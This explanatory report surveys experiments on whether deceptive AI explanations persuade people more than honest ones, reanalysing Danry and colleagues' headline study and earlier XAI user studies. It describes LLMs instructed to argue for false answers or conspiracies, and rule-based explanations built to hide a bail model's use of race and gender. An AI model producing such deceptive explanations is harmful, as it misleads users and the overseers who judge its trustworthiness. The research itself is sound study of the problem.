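# Do deceptive AI explanations persuade people more than honest ones?

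## What a deceptive explanation is, and what "persuades more" can mean

Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually explain their answers. If someone asks an LLM whether most South Americans live in Brazil, it will usually add a paragraph of reasons to its yes or no. It can also write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. In recent years, psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments on how people respond to these explanations, and in particular whether people believe an AI more when it argues for something false than when it argues for something true.

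In the best-known experiment, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) reported that deceptive explanations changed beliefs about news headlines more than honest ones did. Later experiments with quizzes, reasoning problems and conspiracy theories mostly found that deception and honesty were about equally persuasive, or that the truth had an advantage under some conditions. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a good deal of it arises because "explanation", "deceptive" and "persuades more" can each mean several things.

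### Answers with and without reasons

Here, an explanation means a set of reasons offered for an answer. An answer without reasons is a bare verdict. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) includes both in its test materials. One question is whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The bare verdict is a one-sentence no. The version with an explanation also gives Brazil's population as roughly 213 million and the continent's as about 440 million, so Brazil's share is 48 percent.

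Danry and colleagues call an explanation deceptive when it tries to justify the claim that true information is false, or that false information is true. In this report, a deceptive explanation must also be one that the experimenters had the AI give. An honest explanation consists of reasons an AI gives for the correct answer. The persuader is the AI or human assigned to argue for a given answer.

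### Deception, error and self-description

The condition about the experimenters separates deception from error. In the first of the two studies in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 16 people worked through factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT, which had no instructions to mislead them. Its first reply was wrong in 13 of 48 attempts, and in nine of those 13 the person ended up agreeing with the wrong answer. One question was how many grains of rice end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubles from square to square. ChatGPT started from a wrong board size and reasoned from there.

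A model that gives a false answer on instruction can later rate that answer as false. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), researchers told models to give false answers, then showed them the same questions and answers in a new conversation without that instruction. On one set of questions, two models rated the truth of these answers at about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The person reading the answer has no such rating. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked participants why their AI adviser had said incorrect things. Among those whose adviser had argued for the wrong answer in all of the first four conversations, "it made errors" scored 5.7 out of 7 and "someone instructed it to argue for an incorrect answer" scored 5.9. If people cannot tell the two apart, experiments on instructed deception are somewhat relevant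 to ordinary chatbot mistakes as well. The relevance is limited because the model in that experiment was instructed to persuade as effectively as it could, and a chatbot that makes an arithmetic mistake has no such instruction.

Philosophers use "deceive" more strictly. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. "Deceive" is also a success verb, meaning that a listener who doesn't form the false belief hasn't been deceived. Experiments have to drop this success requirement, because otherwise every deceptive explanation would persuade by definition and there would be nothing to measure. The intention to deceive also belongs to the experimenters. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, compares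 the situation to a person reading out a misleading script. The listener may well be deceived, but the strategy came from the script. Experiments of this type therefore provide evidence about human belief but almost none about whether LLMs deceive of their own accord.

In computer science, "explanation" also commonly means an account of how a system arrived at its output. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way and calls an explanation faithful if it correctly describes the causes at work in the model's computation. The paper cites an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined addition with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60", but when asked how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. This explanation counts as honest here because it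 was a good reason to believe that the answer is 95, even though it misdescribed the model's computation. Conversely, a chatbot that miscounts the squares on a Go board and then sets out exactly the calculation it performed has given a faithful explanation of a wrong answer. The persuasion experiments study reasons about the world, regardless of what happened inside the model.

### How experimenters obtain the false side

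The simplest method is sentence completion. Danry and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, a headline followed by "This is TRUE because..." or "This is FALSE because..." to complete. If the headline is false, the first opening yields a deceptive explanation and the second an honest one. Every participant shown the same version of an item reads the same text.

Other researchers assign a chatbot an answer to defend in conversation. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave each quiz question a random tag, visible only to the persuader, that showed whether to steer the quiz taker toward the correct or the incorrect option. Jones and colleagues used a similar method and explicitly allowed their model to produce false information. Conversation is closer to how people use chatbots, and it lets the persuader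 answer objections, but no two participants receive quite the same argument.

Experimenters can also deliberately make an explanation wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a study in which people classified birds with AI support and saw explanations that were either correct or incorrect for the bird shown, and a similar study on architectural styles. This method lets experimenters closely control what is wrong with the explanation, but a careful participant can often catch the errors by looking at the picture, so it is a weak test of how persuasive a well-argued falsehood can be.

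### One participant, several measures

Suppose a participant, Maya, rates statements from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), reads a chatbot's argument about each, and rates them again. A rating above 50 counts as answering "true". Here are her results for three of the statements.

| Statement | Chatbot argues | Before | After | Belief shift | Absolute belief change | Ends on the assigned answer? |
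|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil (false) | true (deceptive) | 40 | 65 | +25 | 25 | yes |
| An octopus has three hearts (true) | false (deceptive) | 60 | 80 | +20 | 20 | no |
| Paris has hosted more Summer Olympics than Tokyo (true) | true (honest) | 70 | 85 | +15 | 15 | yes |

The belief shift is the rating after the message minus the rating before it. Whether a positive or negative shift counts as persuasion depends on which way the persuader was arguing. On the octopus claim, Maya moved 20 points away from the chatbot's position, apparently because she found its argument so poor that she became surer of the opposite. Absolute belief change measures only the size of the shift, so it treats this failure the same as a 20-point shift toward the chatbot's position.

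The choice of measure can reverse the result of a comparison. By absolute change, the two deceptive explanations moved Maya 22.5 points on average and the honest one moved her 15, so deception appears more persuasive. If movement toward the chatbot counts as positive and movement away from it as negative, the deceptive average falls to 2.5 while the honest figure stays at 15. Danry and colleagues used absolute change when they compared deceptive with honest explanations, while Jones and colleagues scored movement toward the persuader.

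Compliance is the share of questions on which a person's final answer matches the one the persuader was assigned, regardless of ratings. Suppose Maya's full list had ten statements, five with honest arguments and five with deceptive ones, and she ended up giving the assigned answer on four of the honest ones and two of the deceptive ones. Her compliance is 80 percent for honest arguments and 40 percent for deceptive ones, which looks like a large advantage for honest arguments. But she already agreed with some of the assigned answers, such as that Paris had hosted more Games, before the chatbot said anything.

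That is why a solo control is needed, a group of people who answer the same questions with no persuader. Suppose they get 70 percent right on both halves of the list. Maya got 80 percent right with honest help, ten points better than the control group, and 60 percent right against deceptive arguments, ten points worse. Compared with the control group, the honest and the deceptive persuader did equally well, although Maya complied with the honest one twice as often.

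Jones and colleagues had no solo group and corrected for the starting point differently. Their main test used disagreement trials, questions on which the persuader argues against the person's initial answer. They assumed that someone with confidence *c* in that answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, would switch by chance with probability (1 − *c*)/2. Someone certain would never switch by chance, and someone wholly unsure would switch half the time. They counted only switching beyond this chance rate as persuasion.

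Two design choices also affect how far a result can be trusted. The first is preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and planned analyses in a public registry before they analyze the data, so that they cannot later pick out the comparison that happened to come out well. The second is whether each participant gets every version of the treatment, which allows comparisons within the same person (a within-subject design), or different people are randomly assigned to different versions (a between-subject design). Many experiments mix the two. Liu and colleagues varied honest and deceptive arguments within each quiz taker, but assigned different people to a chatbot, a human persuader or the solo control.

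### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The statement that "deceptive AI explanations are persuasive" can stand for any of three claims, and each needs its own comparison.

The weakest claim is that deceptive explanations persuade people at all. Researchers test it by comparing participants' beliefs before and after the message, or by comparing participants with a control group that works alone. The claim can be true and alarming, but it implies nothing about honest explanations.

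A stronger claim is that deceptive explanations persuade people more than a false verdict given without reasons does. Testing it requires a group of participants who see only the verdict, such as "this is true" or "the correct answer is A", so that the effect of the reasons can be measured separately.

The title question is instead whether deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones. To answer it, an experiment has to present both kinds of explanation to comparable people with comparable starting beliefs, and score both by the same measure. The opposite result is usually called a truth advantage, which is the extra success a persuader has when the assigned answer is true. If deception persuades more, the truth advantage is negative.

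None of this follows from the weaker claims. An LLM might persuade many people of false answers, and far more of them when it gives reasons, yet persuade even more people of true answers. Danry and colleagues reported support for all three claims but noted that they had not preregistered the comparison of deceptive with honest explanations.

Even if deceptive explanations clearly persuaded people more than honest ones, the reasons they give might not be the cause. Every explanation also contains a verdict, and people may react more strongly when an AI contradicts the facts as they know them. To isolate the effect of the reasons, researchers would need to subtract the effect of a false verdict alone from that of a deceptive explanation, subtract the effect of a true verdict alone from that of an honest explanation, and compare the two results.

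### Hard cases

An explanation can be deceptive even if every fact in it is true and only the conclusion is false. Danry and colleagues imagine a chatbot that defends the headline that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. It names two industrial processes that vaccine makers do use, and draws a false conclusion from them. Philosophers call this paltering. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she replies that he has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her reply is true, but she went on a date with him the night before.

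Paltering works on people in experiments too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told the LLM GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate claims. An automated fact-check rated about 6 percent of its claims as false. Participants' belief in the theories still rose by about 4.6 points out of 100, much less than without the instruction. Such arguments count as deceptive explanations because the definition depends on the answer they support, not on the truth of each sentence.

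The reverse case, lying without deceiving, is more awkward. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by sending them to the cemetery to look for his comrade. By bad luck the comrade is there. The prisoner lied, but what he said was true and he did not deceive them about where the man was. LLMs do something comparable when they invent evidence for a correct conclusion. In one of the experiments by Costello and colleagues, the fact-check rated about 12 percent of claims as false when a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued against conspiracy theories, and about 27 percent when it argued for them. In a human example from Jones and colleagues, an adviser used mistaken reasoning to win a participant over to the right answer.

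Under the definitions used here, these explanations count as honest. This stretches the word, because the label depends on whether the conclusion is true, not on whether the arguer behaved honestly. An experiment comparing deceptive with honest explanations therefore compares false conclusions with true ones, and both kinds of explanation can contain invented facts, usually in unequal amounts. To learn whether invented facts persuade better than real ones, an experimenter has to keep the conclusion the same and change the facts, which is roughly what the accuracy instruction to GPT-4o did.

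## Misleading explanations in user studies before chatbots

Before chatbots, most AI systems that advised people were classifiers, which assign a label to a case, such as a photo of a bird or a defendant's record. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) tried to make these labels easier to judge by attaching explanations: a list of the most important features, a set of if-then rules, highlighted words in a text, or a sentence filled in from a template. Few of these explanations were arguments in the ordinary sense, but the user studies tested whether people notice bad reasons, and in some studies the researchers supplied bad reasons on purpose.

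### Reasons with no content

XAI researchers who worry about empty explanations often cite a field experiment from psychology. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), experimenters approached people at a university copying machine in New York and asked to go first. Some gave no reason, some said they were in a rush, and others said "because I have to make copies", which is not a real reason, since everyone at a copier has to make copies.

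The favor counted as small if the person had more pages to copy than the experimenter. For small favors, 9 of 15 people agreed when they heard no reason, 14 of 15 when they heard the empty one, and 15 of 16 when they heard about the rush. For large favors, the empty reason made no difference: 6 of 25 people agreed when they heard it and 6 of 25 when they heard no reason, compared with 10 of 24 when they heard about the rush.

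Popular accounts tend to leave out the large favors and conclude that any "because" works as well as a good reason. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) pooled the results for small and large favors and got agreement rates of 37.5 percent with no reason, 50 percent with the empty reason and 62.5 percent with the real one. The 12.5-point difference between the empty reason and no reason has a standard error (a measure of chance variation) of about 11 points, so it could easily be noise.

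In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), Folkes ran three more experiments at copying machines. In the first, people agreed to the request less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were listening to the content. The other two reused some of the original requests and did not reproduce the original result. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the popular one.

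*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the same idea on software. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw placebo explanations, for example that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The last ten saw real explanations of how the app worked out calories and nutrients and how certain it was.

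Nobody chose the salad in the group without explanations, while four people did in each of the other two groups. Two of ten people agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations when they saw no explanation, compared with nine of ten with placebo explanations and all ten with real ones. These groups are tiny, and the paper only describes the answers, without significance tests. The placebo gave an empty reason for the recommended meal, "since it was calculated by the algorithm", but it also told users that they would get the best result with that meal. The four people in that group who picked the salad said that they wanted the best result for the mother.

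Poor explanations can also make a system seem less credible. In an image-classification experiment reported in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), participants underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human.

### Hiding what a model uses

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) designed explanations to get people to trust an untrustworthy model. The model predicted whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit a new crime. The data came from US court records on about 32,000 defendants.

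First, the researchers asked 47 law students which of the 37 recorded features a bail model should use and which it should leave out. The features most students wanted to leave out were race and gender, and the ones most wanted to include were previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two. One of its rules labeled African American men who didn't pay rent as risky. Finally, they ran an algorithm to find short sets of if-then rules that matched the model's predictions as closely as possible. They could ban features from these rules or make the search favor them, whether or not the model used them.

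This works because features are correlated. The usual test of such an explanation is its fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules give the same prediction as the model. Suppose two features *x*₁ and *x*₂ always have the same value, and the model predicts "risky" whenever *x*₂ ≥ 0. The rule "risky whenever *x*₁ ≥ 0" then has a fidelity of 100 percent, although the model doesn't use *x*₁.

Real features match less neatly, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved a more general condition. An explanation that looks acceptable but hides the forbidden features exists whenever

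*L* + 2*ε*<sub>R</sub> + *ε*<sub>A</sub> ≤ *ε*<sub>+</sub>

Here *L* is the error of the best unrestricted explanation, and *ε*<sub>+</sub> is the largest error a user would tolerate. The term *ε*<sub>R</sub> measures how badly the best acceptable model (one with the wanted features and without the forbidden ones) imitates the original. It counts twice because the proof goes from the original model to this substitute and back. The term *ε*<sub>A</sub> is the extra error from having to describe the substitute in acceptable rules. So if other features can stand in for race and gender, someone can write a highly accurate explanation that mentions neither.

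In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail time and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | shown | absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | shown | shown | 98.9% | 10% |
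| Explanation with none of the four | hidden | absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted features | hidden | shown | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so 9.1 percent is probably one student and the exact percentages mean little. But the gap between students who saw race and gender in the rules and students who didn't is too large to attribute to chance. It appeared even though the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

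The students' written answers show that they mainly checked whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. This was a sensible check, but the researchers had built the explanation to pass it. When six other students could explore the model by asking for different explanations, such as explanations of its predictions for defendants of different races, only one trusted the model.

The jump from 10 to 88 percent shows that hiding a damaging fact about a model can persuade people to accept it. The false explanation was about the model rather than the world, and the accurate one gave students an excellent reason to reject the model. Because the experiment didn't compare equally good cases for a true and a false conclusion, it isn't strong evidence that deception persuades more than honesty.

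### Reasons for wrong predictions

An AI that explains every prediction also explains its wrong ones, so its explanations can mislead people even if nobody designed them to. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studied the effect of such explanations on three tasks. Crowd workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The explanations were highlighted words for the reviews and a written argument of one or two sentences for the LSAT questions. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, but no explanation. Each condition had about 100 people. The researchers picked items on which the AI was about as accurate as a person working alone, which was 84 percent for the reviews and 65 percent for the LSAT questions.

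Overall, explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. On beer reviews, people got 88 percent right with highlights and 89 percent right with the AI's confidence alone. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. This helped them when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and the average combines these opposite effects.

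The AI was right on 42 of the beer reviews and wrong on eight, so for the two effects to cancel out, the average loss on a wrong prediction has to be about five times the average gain on a right one. But people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence already got most of the reviews right, so explanations of correct answers had little left to improve. The larger loss therefore doesn't by itself show that false explanations are more persuasive than true ones.

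Book reviews were an exception, with explanations raising accuracy by about 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy to spot, and that people relied on it less after seeing a few. They also tried showing the evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then accepted the AI's uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

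*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) separately varied whether an AI's prediction was right and whether its explanation fitted that prediction. The 136 participants, some recruited through birding and conservation groups, named 12 birds from photos, first alone and then with the AI's suggestion. The suggestion was right for six birds and wrong for six. In each set of six, three explanations fitted the suggested species and three didn't. For some participants, the explanation was three photos of supposedly similar birds. For the others, it was a template sentence about features such as a yellow belly or a grey head.

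Bird experts who had the right answer were much more likely to abandon it after the AI suggested a wrong one if the example photos matched the AI's suggestion. They kept their own answer 57 percent of the time when the photos didn't match the suggestion, but only 29 percent of the time when all three photos showed the suggested species. With template sentences, the difference was in the opposite direction and was not significant.

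When the AI disagreed with a correct answer, non-experts kept their answer at most 6 percent of the time, whatever the explanation, although this figure probably rests on few cases because they knew little about birds. When the AI was right, they adopted its suggestion 91 percent of the time with matching photos and 65 percent with mismatched ones. With sentences, the figures were 89 percent for accurate ones and 86 percent for false ones. Three photos of different birds look wrong at a glance, whereas spotting a false sentence about a warbler's head takes some knowledge of warblers. Whether the AI said its suggestion was "definitely" right or "might be" made no detectable difference to how often people followed it.

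*Imperfections of XAI*, a later paper by Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, also concludes that imperfect explanations affect how much people rely on AI, and adds that a person's cognitive style matters. It also reports on 136 participants and apparently draws on the same experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Wrong reasons for right answers

Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) reported that misleading explanations influenced people solving logic puzzles even though the AI's advice was correct. They called this an "XAI halo effect". A person who follows correct advice with a bad explanation gets that question right but may apply the bad reasoning to the next one.

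*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the effects of AI advice last after the advice stops. In the study, 160 people, 40 per group, classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They classified six buildings alone, then 12 with whatever help their group received, then six more alone. The study dates from the chatbot era, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations, but participants read a fixed text and could not reply. The AI's answer was always correct, even when the explanation was not. For example, an incorrect explanation for a Georgian building cited strong vertical lines and geometric forms, which are features of Art Deco.

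The table gives the percentage of buildings that each group classified correctly. The first column follows from the final scores and the reported improvements.

| Group | Alone, before | With help | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2 | 60.8 | 51.3 |
| Bare verdict | 51.6 | 87.9 | 65.4 |
| Verdict with correct explanation | 58.8 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| Verdict with incorrect explanation | 52.1 | 86.0 | 63.3 |

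In their preprint, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) called the difference in final scores between people who read correct and incorrect explanations significant, and took it as support for a lasting loss of skill. But the p-value was 0.085, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. In the 2025 journal version, they report the same numbers and state that these do not support the hypothesis. Most of the gap also existed from the start, since the groups were almost seven points apart before they saw any advice and nine points apart at the end. People who read incorrect explanations improved by 11 points, compared with 14 for the other group. Yet the journal abstract refers to impaired procedural knowledge, and *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* repeats the claim that incorrect explanations made people worse at the task afterwards.

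Two other results are better supported. While people had the AI's help, those given incorrect explanations did worse than those given correct ones (86.0 against 92.5 percent), so bad explanations led some of them to reject a right answer. At the end, participants described each style in their own words. Those who had read incorrect explanations scored 54.6 out of 100, significantly below the 62.4 of those who had seen only verdicts without explanations, but not significantly below the 60.0 of those who had read correct explanations. The session took 15 minutes on average, so any "lasting" effect was measured only a few minutes later.

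### The missing comparison

The bird and review studies suggest that people often accept reasons without checking them, especially when checking takes knowledge they don't have. But Spitzer and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI when they made its advice easier to verify.

These studies don't show whether a false explanation persuades more than a true one, because their false explanations were usually also worse explanations. In the bird and architecture experiments, an "incorrect" explanation didn't fit the AI's own answer, whereas a chatbot's deceptive explanation fits the false answer as well as the model can make it. Other researchers compared different methods of generating explanations, but *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* points out that those explanations also differed in appearance and complexity,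 so nobody can attribute the results to correctness alone.

The LSAT task of Bansal and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison. One of the researchers condensed the preparation book's explanations of the right answers to at most two sentences. For the wrong options, which the book didn't defend, the researchers wrote supporting arguments of similar tone and length. Under the definitions used here, these are honest and deceptive explanations of roughly equal quality. The study also had a solo control. But the AI was right on 13 questions and wrong on only seven, and the questions may have differed in how hard they were for people. The researchers also analyzed overall accuracy rather than which arguments moved people further.

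The researchers wrote these arguments by hand because they found no automated method that could produce reasonable ones. Language models could soon do this, and by 2022 a group at MIT had used one to compare deceptive explanations with honest ones.

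## The experiment on news headlines and trivia

The MIT group ran a small experiment, published in 2022, and a much larger one, published in 2024 and 2025. Deceptive explanations were as convincing as honest ones in the first experiment and more convincing in the second.

### The first experiment, with 14 headlines

In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing as Honest*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022) had 128 people judge 14 news headlines, some true and some false. Participants rated each headline from "definitely false" to "definitely true", read an explanation written by GPT-3, and rated the headline again. The researchers randomly varied whether the explanation was honest or deceptive, and whether they attributed it to a human fact-checker or an AI system. They converted the ratings into accuracy scores out of 100.

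| | Before | After honest explanations | After deceptive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 53.1 | 83.9 | 41.7 |
| False headlines | 62.7 | 79.3 | 25.8 |

The researchers concluded that people were just as likely to believe deceptive explanations as honest ones. The results support this, since honest explanations raised accuracy by 23.7 points and deceptive ones lowered it by 24.2, averaged over the two kinds of headline. But the researchers inferred it from the finding that deceptive explanations significantly reduced accuracy, which only shows that those explanations persuaded people to some extent.

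People moved further when the explanation argued that the headline was true, a difference the averages don't show. Honest explanations argued this for true headlines, where they had an effect of 30.8 points, against 11.4 for deceptive ones. Deceptive explanations argued it for false headlines, where they had an effect of 36.9 points, against 16.6 for honest ones.

Labeling the explanations as written by a human or by an AI made no significant difference. Accuracy was 56.1 percent with the human label and 57.6 percent with the AI label, and people reported almost the same trust in both.

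### How the researchers made the explanations

The larger experiment used the same method but included more headlines, as well as trivia. It first appeared as a preprint by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, and then as the 2025 conference paper.

The researchers started with 40 headlines. They showed GPT-3 twelve sample explanations from a dataset of fact-checks by journalists at PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, and had it write five honest and five deceptive explanations for each headline. A program ranked these by how close they were in meaning to the headline and how little they repeated themselves. After instruction from a professional fact-checker, the researchers checked whether each of the highest-ranked explanations was true and whether it was logically valid. They threw out explanations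 that failed the truth check, then removed others at random to balance the set.

This left 28 headlines, 17 true and 11 false, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. The two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity. The researchers used the same procedure for 28 trivia statements from a true-or-false quiz in *Cosmopolitan*.

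An explanation counted as logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the AI's verdict was right. In the published list, about half of the deceptive explanations for headlines were valid, as were about half of the honest ones. The simplest way to write a valid deceptive explanation is to deny a true headline. For the true headline that Biden had visited US troops in Poland, GPT-3 wrote that he had never done so and had visited troops in Germany instead. A reader who hasn't followed the news can't tell that this is false. By contrast, the deceptive explanation for a headline about harm from COVID vaccines was invalid because it was about the spread of measles.

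Many of the honest explanations were poor as well. One dismissed the false headline that Anthony Fauci had won the Nobel Peace Prize because Barack Obama had won it in 2009. Another supported a true headline about President Biden's falling approval ratings by citing a poll about "the vice presidents job approval rating". The experiment therefore compared short explanations of uneven quality from an old model, and a model that wrote better might have produced a different gap in persuasiveness between the deceptive and honest ones.

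### What participants did

The researchers recruited US citizens through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of these, 589 judged headlines and about 610 judged trivia. Roughly half of each group saw only the AI's verdict ("This is TRUE"), and the other half also saw an explanation.

Each person rated 20 statements in random order on a slider from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After seeing the AI's feedback, they could revise their rating. The slider started at their first rating, so leaving it there counted as no change. This may have kept all the changes small.

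The AI was wrong on about half of the statements each person saw, which is no better than random guessing on true-or-false questions. Participants learned only at the end that some of the feedback had been deceptive.

*Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), MIT Media Lab's public summary of the study, describes people as getting feedback from "either a deceptive or accurate AI" and calls the persuader a chatbot. Both descriptions are misleading, because everyone got a mixture of right and wrong feedback and nobody could reply to it.

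### Deceptive explanations against honest ones

Danry and colleagues made the comparison in the paper's title using only the 300 people who had read explanations of headlines. They measured absolute belief change.

| | Change after honest explanations | Change after deceptive explanations | Difference | Standard error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 4% |
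| False headlines | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 2% |

The paper's appendix labels these two sets of results "Trivia Items" and "News Headlines", but according to the text they are for true and false headlines. The text is almost certainly right. The two sets have 3,664 and 2,336 ratings, which add up to exactly 6,000, or 20 ratings from each of 300 people. The split also fits a list of 17 true headlines and 11 false ones. If one set covered trivia, it should have about 6,200 ratings of its own.

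Deceptive explanations moved people about 74 percent further than honest ones on both kinds of headline. Because the honest explanations moved people only a little, the differences amount to only 10 and 7 percent of the slider's length. Whether an explanation was honest or deceptive accounts for only 2 to 4 percent of the variation in how far people moved. The rest comes from differences between people, headlines and individual explanations.

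The estimates are fairly imprecise. The standard errors imply 95 percent confidence intervals of roughly 0.24 to 0.56 for true headlines and 0.09 to 0.49 for false ones. They take into account that ratings by the same person, or of the same headline, tend to be similar. But standard errors corrected in this way tend to be too small when there are few groups, and there were only 11 false headlines.

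The title also inaccurately says that people changed their beliefs "more often" after deceptive explanations. The analysis compares the average size of the changes, not how many people changed their minds.

The abstract describes the experiment as preregistered, but the comparison between deceptive and honest explanations was not. That comparison may also have been added late. When Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues released their data in July 2023, in a repository called *deceptive-ai*, the abstract compared deceptive explanations only with verdicts given without explanations. The claim that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones appeared in the 2024 preprint, which used the same data. The claim may still be true, but it needs to be confirmed with new data.

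The group's first experiment doesn't provide that confirmation. Deceptive explanations had their weakest effect on true headlines in that experiment, lowering accuracy by 11.4 points out of 100. In the larger experiment they had their strongest effect on true headlines, with an average change of 0.94 points on a scale four points wide, or about 24 out of 100. Honest explanations had more effect than deceptive ones on true headlines in the first experiment, but less in the larger one. The 2025 paper doesn't cite the first experiment or discuss the reversal. Since the researchers generated the explanations in the same way both times, the choice of headlines probably matters a great deal.

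### What the reasons added to the verdict

The paper's other main claim is that deceptive explanations persuade people more than bare false verdicts do. To test it, Danry and colleagues fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the average final rating in each condition. For headlines it is

rating = 1.68 + 1.94 *T* − 0.07 *E* + 0.71 *D* + 0.22 *TE* − 1.72 *TD* + 0.32 *DE* − 0.72 *TDE*

*T* is 1 if the headline is true, *E* is 1 if the AI gives an explanation, and *D* is 1 if the AI's verdict is wrong. Each is 0 otherwise. Terms with several letters, called interaction terms, apply only when all their letters are 1.

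For a false headline that the AI calls true without giving reasons, only *D* is 1, so the average rating is 1.68 + 0.71 = 2.39. With a deceptive explanation, *E* and *DE* are also 1, so the average is 1.68 − 0.07 + 0.71 + 0.32 = 2.64. The table lists the averages calculated this way for every condition, including trivia, which has its own coefficients.

| Statement | AI's verdict | Bare verdict | With explanation | Added by the reasons |
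|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headline | false (right) | 1.68 | 1.61 | −0.07 |
| False headline | true (wrong) | 2.39 | 2.64 | +0.25 |
| True headline | true (right) | 3.62 | 3.77 | +0.15 |
| True headline | false (wrong) | 2.61 | 2.36 | −0.25 |
| False trivia | false (right) | 2.29 | 2.27 | −0.02 |
| False trivia | true (wrong) | 3.48 | 3.47 | −0.01 |
| True trivia | true (right) | 3.81 | 3.90 | +0.09 |
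| True trivia | false (wrong) | 2.43 | 2.25 | −0.18 |

Deceptive reasons thus moved beliefs about headlines by a quarter of a point more than the false verdict alone did. The paper's text gives larger numbers, reporting that explanations raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. But these are interaction terms, not differences between a deceptive explanation and a bare false verdict. The 0.32 is the effect of adding reasons to a false verdict (+0.25) minus the effect of adding them to a correct one (−0.07). The −0.72 is how much that difference changes from false headlines to true ones, so reading it as the effect on true headlines makes that effect look almost three times as large as it was.

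A quarter of a point was enough to reverse which headlines people found more believable. After false verdicts with no explanation, people on average still rated true headlines slightly above false ones (2.61 against 2.39). After deceptive explanations, they rated false headlines higher (2.64 against 2.36).

The table also separates the effect of the AI's reasons from that of its verdict, which allows a fairer test of whether deceptive reasons are more persuasive than honest ones. On false headlines, deceptive reasons added 0.25 points in the direction of the AI's verdict and honest reasons added 0.07. On true headlines, deceptive reasons added 0.25 points and honest reasons added 0.15. Deceptive reasons therefore had the larger effect in both cases, by 0.18 and 0.10 points, but the paper doesn't test these differences. They are close in size to the standard errors of the interaction terms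 (0.12 and 0.19), so they could easily be due to chance.

### Which way people moved

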